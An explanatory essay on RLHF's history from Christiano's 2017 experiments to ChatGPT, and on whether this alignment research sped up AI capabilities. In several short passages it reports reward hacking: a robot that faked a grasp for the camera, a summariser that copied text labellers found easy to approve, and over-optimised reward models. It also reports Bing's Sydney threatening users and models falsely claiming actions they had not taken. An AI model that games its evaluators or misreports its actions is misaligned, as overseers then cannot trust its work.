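# Capability externalities of research aimed at competitive alignment

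## What is competitive alignment, and what is a capability externality?

AI alignment is the effort to get an AI system to try to do what its developers or users want. Competitive alignment uses methods that leave a system about as capable and cheap as an unaligned rival, so that developers have no reason to avoid them. Critics worry that a method companies are glad to use may also make AI more useful, bring money into the industry and hasten the arrival of systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe. An unintended effect of this kind is called a capability externality.

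Most of the argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to prefer. RLHF began as alignment research, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes it as both a technique for studying alignment and a practical way of preparing models for release.

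### Alignment and the alignment tax

Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, defined an aligned system in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". This definition concerns the system's aim rather than its skill, so an aligned system can still fail at most tasks, and a very capable system can work efficiently towards something its users never wanted.

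Aligning a system usually has a cost, called the alignment tax. LessWrong's wiki entry *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned alternative, including developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team that applied RLHF to GPT-3, divides the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do. A development tax is the expense of researchers, computation and human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a raw model and having one fit for release. Leike cares about all three because they hinder adoption, most of all in a highly competitive market.

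Christiano argued for competitive methods in his 2017 post *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*. He wrote that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI, for example by building a spreadsheet instead, and that the only question is how much one has to sacrifice. If aligned systems are more expensive or less capable, then by default whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient systems, and a careful developer cannot change that alone. Regulation might restrain all developers, but a country that restricted its own industry would risk losing its lead to a less prudent country. Christiano granted that society can make some sacrifice for safety, but a larger sacrifice makes the necessary agreement harder to reach. He therefore asked for methods that add minimal overhead, lose little performance and leave developers free to use whatever techniques work best.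 More precisely, he wanted the share of resources that goes to alignment to fall towards zero as systems become more powerful.

The LessWrong entry treats a tax of zero as the best case. *The case for a negative alignment tax* raises the possibility of a tax below zero, where the aligned version is the better product. A company would then adopt the method even if it had no interest in safety.

The side effect comes from companies' reasons for adopting alignment methods. A method could meet Christiano's requirement without improving the product, if it added no expense and changed nothing else. But almost every method takes data, training and time, so a company that adopts one voluntarily must expect a benefit that justifies them. That benefit might be a smaller risk of scandal or lawsuits. Often it will be a model that customers like more, because a system that tries to do what its user wants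 is most of what a customer hopes to buy.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an example. It describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, its 2020 language model, into the instruction-following InstructGPT models. The paper, which Christiano co-wrote, discusses the alignment tax in much the same terms as he does elsewhere, and warns that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption". The tax in computation was tiny. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Yet RLHF did more to make the model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size, and the paper concludes that spending on alignment was at the time more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought. This is good news for alignment research, but a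 product manager with no interest in alignment could have drawn the same conclusion from the result.

### From base model to RLHF

The raw material is a base model, which is a language model with no training except in predicting text. Developers feed it a huge quantity of writing and adjust it until it gives high probability to each next token (a word or part of a word). Such a model can contain a great deal of knowledge and still be awkward to use, because continuing a text is a different job from answering it. Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with more story assignments, as though the request were one line of a worksheet. InstructGPT wrote about the frog. (The researchers picked this prompt to make the point, though they did not pick among the outputs.)

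Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest remedy. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the base model further to imitate those answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage. However, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this training does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing the wrong one of two synonyms. It also requires people who can produce good answers, which is often harder than recognising them.

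RLHF therefore adds judgements to the demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues worked on summaries of posts from Reddit, the discussion site. A labeller read a post and two summaries of it and chose the better summary, and the team released a dataset of almost 65,000 such comparisons. They then trained a reward model to predict the choices. This was a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer, which puts out a single number, the score. The scores translate into a prediction by the formula

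P = 1/(1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

where r1 and r2 are the scores of the two summaries and P is the probability that a person prefers the first.

Suppose the reward model scores the first summary 2 and the second 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

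Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice. If the labeller picked the first summary, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the labeller picked the second, to which the reward model gave only a 27% chance, the loss is 1.31 and training adjusts the scores in the other direction nearly three times as strongly. After many thousands of such corrections, the reward model can score summaries that no person has rated, though it still makes mistakes.

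The language model then writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring summaries more probable. This repeats many times, and no person has to read the summaries as they are produced. On Reddit posts, people preferred the summaries of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised fine-tuning.

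A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, though, and training a language model hard against it will exploit the imperfections. The reward models of Stiennon and colleagues were biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model preferred the improved version 63% of the time, while human judges did so 76% of the time. The team also trained a series of language models, optimising each more strongly for the reward model's score than the last, and asked labellers to judge the output. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until a high score predicted that people would dislike a summary.

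The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting point, which is normally the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. Instead of the plain score r, the language model trains on

R = r − β × log(p/q)

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to the text, q is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets how heavily drift counts. Take an invented case with β at 0.2. A summary scores 2, but the new model is 20 times as likely to write it as the old one was. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.6 and the summary earns 1.4. Another summary with a score of 1.5 and no drift earns the full 1.5, and training favours it. The penalty keeps the text close to the kind that the reward model saw in its own training, where its scores are most trustworthy, and it discourages the model from settling on a single way of writing. *Fine-Tuning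 Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used a penalty of this kind, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as a typical part of RLHF.

### What counts as a capability externality

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) introduced the term "capability externality" in a narrow sense. General capabilities here include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and the ability to make sequences of decisions. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to raise some measure of safety, and one new model scores higher on safety with the same general capabilities, while another scores higher on both. The second model's extra general capability is the externality. Greater intelligence can help or harm safety, so it is unclear whether that model makes the world safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not claim that capabilities are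 bad in themselves. They give learning from users' preferences as an example of safety work with a predictable externality, because "users prefer smarter models".

In the wider debate, people use "capability externality" for nearly any way that safety research advances AI, including by making it more useful or speeding up its development. This groups together effects that need different evidence.

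Hendrycks and Mazeika had improvements in general capabilities in mind when they wrote about capability externalities. If the objection to RLHF is that it causes such improvements, then the trained model should be able to do things the base model could not, and tests of ability should show this, though how well such tests work is disputed.

A model can become more useful to customers while getting worse at some tasks, as the InstructGPT results show. Labellers preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT model to that of GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Yet the first RLHF models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, common-sense completion and translation from French. This was a performance tax in Leike's sense. The researchers removed most of it by mixing ordinary text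 prediction back into training, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on some of the tests. Part of the gain in usefulness came from making existing abilities easier to reach, and was also available without RLHF. When the researchers put a few well-chosen examples in front of GPT-3's prompt, the preference for InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%.

Gains in alignment and gains in capability are not always easy to separate. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This improvement could be described as making the model more useful to customers or more honest. Some of it may also be plain accuracy, which Hendrycks and Mazeika count as a general capability. The public tests are also a poor match for how people used these models. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers'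 use, so a lower score on those tasks doesn't necessarily mean the model is less capable at the other 82%.

The least technical effect is more investment and more competitors. A product that many people want brings in revenue, which attracts investors and rivals, whose money pays for larger models and more research. A method could start this process without making a model more capable, by making an existing model pleasant enough to sell, so finding no improvement on ability tests would not rule out this effect. The relevant measure is counterfactual acceleration, meaning how much sooner something happens because of a piece of work, after allowing for what others would have done without it. Large acceleration shortens timelines, the field's word for estimates of when AI of a given power will arrive. However, a delay may also create an overhang, which is unused potential that builds up and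 may be released suddenly afterwards, so some of the time gained early could be lost later.

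## How did RLHF pass from alignment research into ChatGPT?

RLHF took about seven years to go from a blog post to ChatGPT, and a small group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, did nearly all of the development. The fullest first-hand account is Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He wrote it to defend the work shortly after ChatGPT came out, so his explanation of the motives deserves some caution, but the papers from those years support it on most points.

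### The first experiments

Christiano first wrote on the subject in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train it to take highly rated actions, rather than try to write down human values as a formula. *Efficient feedback*, one of his early posts on Arbital, deals with the practical problem that each new system needs fresh feedback. One set of labelled pictures can train many image classifiers, but a person's rating of a decision is useful mainly for the system that made it.

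Christiano expected the simple version to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But he found that before 2017 most machine learning researchers, and many in alignment, had a more boring objection, which was that human judgement cost too much to train on. They therefore took little interest in the deeper problems. The more elaborate schemes he had in mind also needed expensive feedback, so no one could build them. He worked on RLHF to overcome the objection about cost and draw people to the deeper problems and the more elaborate schemes.

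Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He first considered an experiment in which a program would supply the feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would make a more compelling demonstration. This led to a joint project with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training the system.

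A simulated robot learned to do backflips in this way from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula to reward backflips, but it produced less elegant ones. Results on the Atari games were mixed. In a driving game, human feedback worked better than the game's own score as a training signal, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q\*bert, the system never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. But people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that using a separate reward model cut the need for human interaction by a factor of roughly a thousand.

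The basic idea of RLHF was older than the alignment team's interest in it. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites a long line of work on learning from human ratings and rankings, and its algorithm follows the same approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Christiano and his co-authors scaled the approach up to large neural networks and much more complicated behaviour.

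OpenAI announced the result in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which presented the result as a step towards safe AI and as typical of the safety team's work. The announcement also reported that a robot meant to grasp an object had instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the evaluator to have succeeded. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth.

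The paper gave two reasons for the work. AI systems might pursue objectives that differ from what people value, and many useful tasks, such as scrambling an egg, have goals that are hard to specify. Solving the second problem "would greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". The researchers therefore expected the gain in usefulness, even if they did not foresee a product like ChatGPT.

### Language models, debate and amplification

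Christiano wanted to move to language right away. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who later developed the first GPT model, helped him build a prototype with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one piece at a time. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Transformers, the design behind the GPT models, had not yet come out. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of something more ambitious by the end of that year. He later judged both estimates too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

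Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI during the same months. According to Christiano, Irving was even more convinced that alignment should be studied in language models, and in 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune them. Both men meant RLHF as a first step. RLHF depends on people being able to tell good work from bad, which is an obvious weakness, and they wanted methods for work that people cannot judge alone. Irving favoured debate and Christiano amplification.

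In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and each tries to expose mistakes in the other's case. A person then judges the argument, in the hope that judging is easier than finding the right answer without help.

In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has AI systems answer those, and combines the results. Developers then train a new system to give the combined answer directly, and that system helps the person with even harder questions.

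Either method needs a model that can use language and learn from a small amount of expensive human judgement, and RLHF was supposed to provide one. Leike was pursuing a similar programme at DeepMind. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defined the problem as getting agents to "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", and proposed first learning a reward function from feedback.

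Irving's team published its first result, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, in September 2019. Besides the penalty for drift, the paper contains an early example of what can go wrong. The team used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. For style, 5,000 comparisons were enough. When the goal was vivid description, people preferred the trained model's continuation of a story to the original model's 86% of the time. Summaries took 60,000 comparisons, and the results initially looked even better, with labellers preferring the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time.

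The researchers found this figure worrying. Their model had become what they called a "smart copier", lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and labellers could work quickly by mainly checking for copied sentences. Copying did at least help accuracy, as the researchers judged 26 of 30 of the model's Reddit summaries accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model with only supervised fine-tuning. Yet labellers slightly preferred the first three sentences of the post to the model's summary.

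The labellers rewarded what was easy to check, and the model learned to produce it. This was a harmless case of the problem that debate and amplification are meant to address.

### Why safety researchers trained larger models

The 2019 work was done alongside GPT-2 and needed much of the same infrastructure. Some of the people scaling up language models at OpenAI did so partly for safety reasons. Amodei says on his website that he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he calls himself a co-inventor of RLHF.

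In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the founders of the company that Amodei and several colleagues set up after leaving OpenAI, Amodei said that RLHF on language models was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models were not smart enough for it. Another founder added that the scaling work belonged to the safety team Amodei had started, and that the team thought forecasting AI trends would get people to take them, and safety, seriously. Amodei agreed.

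People who have since built a company on large models have some reason to remember their motives this way, but Amodei did not invent the connection afterwards. He told a journalist much the same in 2019, when he said he wanted a language model good enough for a real conversation about human values.

"The whole reason" still seems too strong, because the forecasting work produced a separate motive. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* recounts that in 2019 several future founders worked out scaling laws, which describe how a model improves predictably with more parameters and training data. These results were part of the justification for GPT-3, whose training the same group led. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the group believed models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without end, and that developers would need something besides scale. Matuschak's research notes, *Anthropic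 AI*, record him describing the bet in 2022 as "scaling plus safety". Amodei also reportedly argued inside OpenAI for scaling as fast as possible while delaying release, which would give the company a lead and time to make its models safe.

The largest model that OpenAI's alignment team trained with human feedback for its next paper, in 2020, had 6.7 billion parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. RLHF might explain why the group wanted something better than the first GPT, but it does not explain a model 26 times as large as the one the team went on to use, unless they were already thinking of the harder tasks that debate and amplification would involve.

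The scaling that produced GPT-3 is separate from the side effects of RLHF, although the same people were involved in both and critics often discuss them together. GPT-3 was a deliberate attempt to build a more capable model, even where the motive was safety, so the gain in capability was not an externality.

### From summaries to InstructGPT

Irving left for DeepMind in 2019, and Christiano took over the team. In its next paper, on summarisation, the team corrected the mistakes of the first. Irving's team had collected judgements continuously while the model trained, which made bad labelling hard to catch in time. Stiennon and colleagues collected them in large batches instead, gave the labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Labellers now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed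 with one another (73%).

The improvement held up under some obvious checks. The model's summaries were longer than its rivals', and people may simply like longer summaries. But after a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time. A model trained only on Reddit posts also wrote good summaries of news articles. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" again gave a long-term reason for the work. It argued that a summariser that makes up facts does little harm and is easy to catch, but that more powerful systems would probably make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

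In Christiano's account, the team polished this result until it "seemed to be production-ready", and the work then split. Some of the team began applying the method to the models OpenAI sold. Ryan Lowe, who had worked on the summarisation paper, came to lead this effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. The others began working towards amplification, starting with simple tasks in which people needed AI systems to solve parts of a problem for them. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike, who had moved there from DeepMind, took over the alignment team.

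RLHF entered commercial use at this split, more than a year before ChatGPT. People from the alignment team made the move deliberately, while the methods meant to compensate for RLHF's weaknesses were still in early experiments.

### The chat project and the release of ChatGPT

ChatGPT came from another team, led by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Schulman had already contributed to RLHF indirectly as an author of PPO, the general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm used to train the language models in both the 2019 and 2020 papers. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, an interview with Patel, he recalled that GPT-2 had not completely convinced him and that he turned his team towards language models only after GPT-3.

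The team's first project in this direction was WebGPT, which answered questions using a web browser. Schulman concluded that the next version should hold a conversation, because people want to ask follow-up questions and the model sometimes needs to ask what they meant. Google already had chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, but he thought they were better suited to entertainment, such as playing a character, than to tasks like rewriting code.

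Schulman's team built its assistant on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022, and worked on it for most of that year. The assistant proved good at helping with programming. Its browsing feature came to matter less because the model had already learned so much in training. Early versions would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi when they could do neither. The team corrected this with a few examples, about 30 as Schulman remembered it, and the model then recognised other limits that the examples had not covered.

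For part of this time, OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort was still instruction-following rather than chat, because its customers used the instruction-following models. When GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, its first fine-tuned versions came from that effort. They were sometimes amazing and often unreliable, and Schulman told Patel that people forgot about chat for a while. His team then combined the instruction-following and chat data to get the strengths of both.

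He thought chat had an advantage in training as well as in use. For instruction-following, labellers have to judge whether a model has completed a text helpfully, which is a vague task. Most people have a clear idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so their judgements produced a more consistent character and more sensible behaviour.

Friends and family of OpenAI's staff tried the assistant for some time before the company released it publicly as ChatGPT in November 2022. Anyone could use it for free, without writing a program or devising an elaborate prompt. It spread very quickly, and a surge of investment and competition followed.

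Anthropic could have released something similar sooner. According to Christiano, it had trained an extremely similar assistant well before ChatGPT's release, but kept it for research and drew hardly any attention to it. He said the company did this deliberately, even though it believed a public demonstration would help it raise money. So a developer that had the method did not have to launch a product. OpenAI chose when and how to release ChatGPT, and that choice contributed to the effects that critics attribute to RLHF.

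The path from alignment research to ChatGPT is well documented. Christiano's 2017 method led to the summarisation work, which some of the same people developed into InstructGPT. The instruction-following data then went into ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained with reinforcement learning. This history does not prove that ChatGPT needed RLHF. Patel asked Schulman whether outsiders could have built it with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. "Not exactly", Schulman replied, because he did not think one round of training on human-written answers would have been enough. But he thought that if GPT-3.5 had been available for fine-tuning, several rounds in which people corrected the model's own answers could have come fairly close without any reinforcement learning, though it would have taken real work.

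## How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF?

Schulman's view that supervised training could have come fairly close is relevant to a dispute that began within two months of ChatGPT's release. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the comments under Christiano's defence of RLHF that RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He concluded that most of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF, and later estimated the share at half or more. If he was right, a method from alignment research caused much of the rush of investment that followed.

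Christiano attributed most of ChatGPT's success to the product. Anyone could try it for free, and OpenAI had trained it to talk with ordinary people, whereas its earlier models were for developers. Most people had also missed how far language models had come since GPT-3, so with ChatGPT they saw more than two years of progress at once. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used supervised training on good dialogues instead of RLHF.

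Habryka thought this last claim was probably the crux. He thought that good dialogues would be much harder to produce than judgements, and that RLHF gave a company finer control, for example to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things. He considered such statements the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought the biggest problem was that the underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

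Habryka's comparison with GPT-3 does not work as he first stated it, because OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a newer and better base model. A fair test would hold the base model fixed and compare RLHF with supervised fine-tuning.

### InstructGPT against its supervised version

Ouyang and colleagues compared the largest InstructGPT model with a version of GPT-3 that had only supervised fine-tuning. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to that version 73% of the time, and to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. Some of the improvement therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, the cheaper step, but RLHF still added a good deal. InstructGPT also kept its advantage over GPT-3 with labellers who had produced none of the training data, and on prompts that customers had written for the older models.

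The preference for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT over the far larger GPT-3 is less useful here. InstructGPT had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, while GPT-3 had neither, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two methods.

The quality of supervised fine-tuning also depends heavily on the examples. OpenAI trained one more copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two collections of academic language tasks written as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred these models only 30% and 27% of the time to the ordinary supervised version, which OpenAI had trained on only about 13,000 prompts. The academic tasks, like the public tests, were a poor match for customers' requests.

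Cost would not have stopped anyone from using either method. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, about a twelfth of what the RLHF version took, and both used far less than training GPT-3. RLHF needed more human work because labellers had to rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts.

The losses on standard tests, and how far mixing in ordinary text prediction repaired them, varied from test to test. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with a few worked examples in the prompt:

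| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised only | RLHF | RLHF with text prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Common-sense completion (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Plain RLHF lowered the model's score by a quarter on SQuADv2 and by a third on translation. The repair recovered all of the SQuADv2 loss and about three-quarters of the translation loss, but it worked less well when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and the repaired model only 15.2, about the same as the supervised version.

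The main evidence of a gain comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Automatic graders rated 25% of GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, compared with 27% of the supervised model's and 69% of InstructGPT's. The rise from 27% to 69% would be a large effect of RLHF specifically, but human graders found a much smaller improvement over GPT-3. InstructGPT's automatic score also fell from 69% to 32% when the prompt told it to decline unless completely certain, because it often declined.

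### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports a simpler comparison for a much stronger model. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

This is good evidence that RLHF taught GPT-4 few new facts. It is weaker evidence about how much RLHF improved GPT-4's usefulness, because a multiple-choice question already fixes the form of the answer. A base model can choose the correct option even if it would respond to a customer's question with more questions.

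RLHF also had effects that the exam average doesn't capture. GPT-4's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right before RLHF, but matched it much less closely afterwards. On TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the RLHF model was far better, although OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF training data contained any of the test.

In the same report, labellers preferred GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's on 70% of 5,214 user prompts, close to the 73% rate at which labellers had preferred InstructGPT to its supervised version. The comparison is loose because the prompts differed and OpenAI had changed its fine-tuning as well as its base model. Still, it suggests that RLHF could improve a model, in labellers' eyes, by about as much as moving to the next generation. This supports Habryka's case more than the exam scores do.

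When Schulman spoke to Patel in 2024, the current version of GPT-4 was about 100 points ahead of the original on Elo, a rating scale borrowed from chess, which means that people would prefer it about 64% of the time. Schulman attributed most of this gain to post-training, the work that developers do on a model after pre-training. But he counted better data, more data and repeated rounds of deployment as post-training, so the gain cannot be credited to RLHF alone.

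### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

OpenAI came close to running the experiment that Habryka and Christiano needed. In 2022 it offered developers two GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained the first with supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on outputs that people had rated highly. It trained the second with reinforcement learning against a reward model.

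Christiano had seen direct comparisons of the two models and thought the difference was real but modest. Another participant disagreed because he had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive for dialogues and thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out. But ChatGPT also had chat data, which neither of the other models was built around, so his experience doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF either.

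Reinforcement learning may not have been the only difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI said it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so text-davinci-003 may have had better data. It may also have gone through the same supervised training as text-davinci-002 before reinforcement learning, and OpenAI may have made other improvements it did not describe. Most of these differences would have favoured the newer model, so the comparison is more likely to overstate the effect of RLHF than to understate it.

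The training of text-davinci-002 also complicates Christiano's argument. OpenAI trained it partly on outputs to which labellers had given top marks, and some people would call that a form of RLHF. The model's success suggests only that OpenAI could have left out the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It doesn't rule out the worry that alignment researchers taught OpenAI to train its models on human judgement.

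There is stronger evidence that the chat format mattered. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 a few days before ChatGPT, and Schulman told Patel that putting a chat interface on the instruction-following model from that time would have got "decently close" to ChatGPT. That model was good at writing and poetry, but less accurate about facts and its own limits. Because the releases were close together, nobody can tell how far text-davinci-003 would have spread without a chat interface. But if Schulman is right, RLHF without the chat training was enough to produce most of ChatGPT's quality, and the model lacked a way for ordinary people to use it.

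### Training on a thousand examples

Six months after ChatGPT's release, Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested how little fine-tuning a strong base model needs (*LIMA*, 2023). They trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. Most of the examples were popular answers from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers wrote 200 of them themselves, in the uniform style of a helpful assistant.

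Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. The table shows the share of prompts on which they rated LIMA's answer equal or better.

| Compared with | LIMA equal or preferred |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

LIMA also tended to beat a copy of LLaMA that the researchers had trained on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. In further tests on a smaller model, better answers and more varied prompts improved results, but using up to 16 times as many examples did not.

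The dialogue result is the closest thing to a test of Christiano's claim. None of the 1,000 training examples was a conversation, and in ten live chats LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues, retrained the model and repeated the chats, and the new version failed on 1 of 46 turns. Ten conversations is a small sample, and the researchers graded the responses themselves. But the improvement is large, and it fits Schulman's memory of using about 30 examples to correct a model's false claims about sending emails.

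LIMA does not show that OpenAI could have done without RLHF in 2022. LLaMA and GPT-3.5 are different base models, so the 65% figure does not isolate the effect of the training method. Some of the test prompts came from colleagues of the people who wrote the training examples, and the two groups had been in close contact. LIMA also benefited from hindsight, because by 2023 people knew what a good assistant's answer looked like, partly because OpenAI had spent years collecting judgements about it.

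*LIMIT* (2023) also found that the results depend on the test. It fine-tuned two other base models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on LIMA's 1,000 examples and on larger sets of instructions. The models trained on LIMA's examples did better when GPT-4 judged their answers, but worse on standard tests such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Training on LIMA's examples plus 1,000 from the larger sets improved results on both. A small supervised set can therefore make answers much more appealing without improving their accuracy as much, and preference studies like LIMA's mostly measure appeal.

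### Embarrassing failures and the Bing chatbot

Whether a company can release a chatbot may depend on how often it says something scandalous rather than on the average quality of its answers. Suppose two chatbots give equally good answers almost all the time, but one says something scandalous in one in every 10,000 conversations and the other in one in every million. With a million conversations a day, the first produces 100 scandals a day and the second produces one. A comparison on 300 prompts would almost certainly miss the difference.

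One participant in the discussion with Christiano guessed that RLHF improved good answers only modestly but did more to prevent bad ones, and that companies base much of the decision to release a model on the bad ones. Another replied that how much bad answers matter depends on the use, because someone who asks for five answers and keeps the best has little reason to mind the worst.

LIMA gives the suggestion some support. The model failed to do what the prompt asked in 6 of 50 checked answers. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog without anyone noticing, it recommended a medicine. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that their model was less robust than commercial products and that a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. But they had included only 13 safety examples,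 and the model might have done better with more.

RLHF does not prevent such failures automatically. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, they had labellers put helpfulness first, even if a request was potentially harmful. The resulting model gave tips on stealing from a grocery store, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to. The supervised version was the least toxic model in their toxicity tests, but labellers also liked its output least, possibly because the output was very short or broken.

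By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI was using RLHF to prevent harmful answers more directly. It added training prompts that asked for harmful content and used GPT-4 to classify the responses. The model received extra reward for refusing these requests properly, and for answering harmless requests it might otherwise have refused. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. This is the kind of fine control Habryka had in mind, but OpenAI had also added supervised data and changed the base model, so it is unclear how much of this reduction came from RLHF.

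Habryka thought Microsoft had provided a better test of RLHF's importance. In February 2023 the company released a chatbot in its search engine Bing, known to users by its internal name, Sydney. In long conversations it could turn hostile, and it threatened some users and professed love to a journalist. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, guessed from its behaviour that Microsoft had fine-tuned it on conversations but had not used RLHF. Habryka inferred that the next best method after RLHF had produced a commercially unviable product, and therefore that RLHF had mattered a great deal.

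Christiano agreed that Microsoft had probably trained its chatbot, Sydney, poorly, but thought that good supervised training would have done much better. For example, Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF. Habryka accepted that bad data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with supervised training alone, the chatbot would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT.

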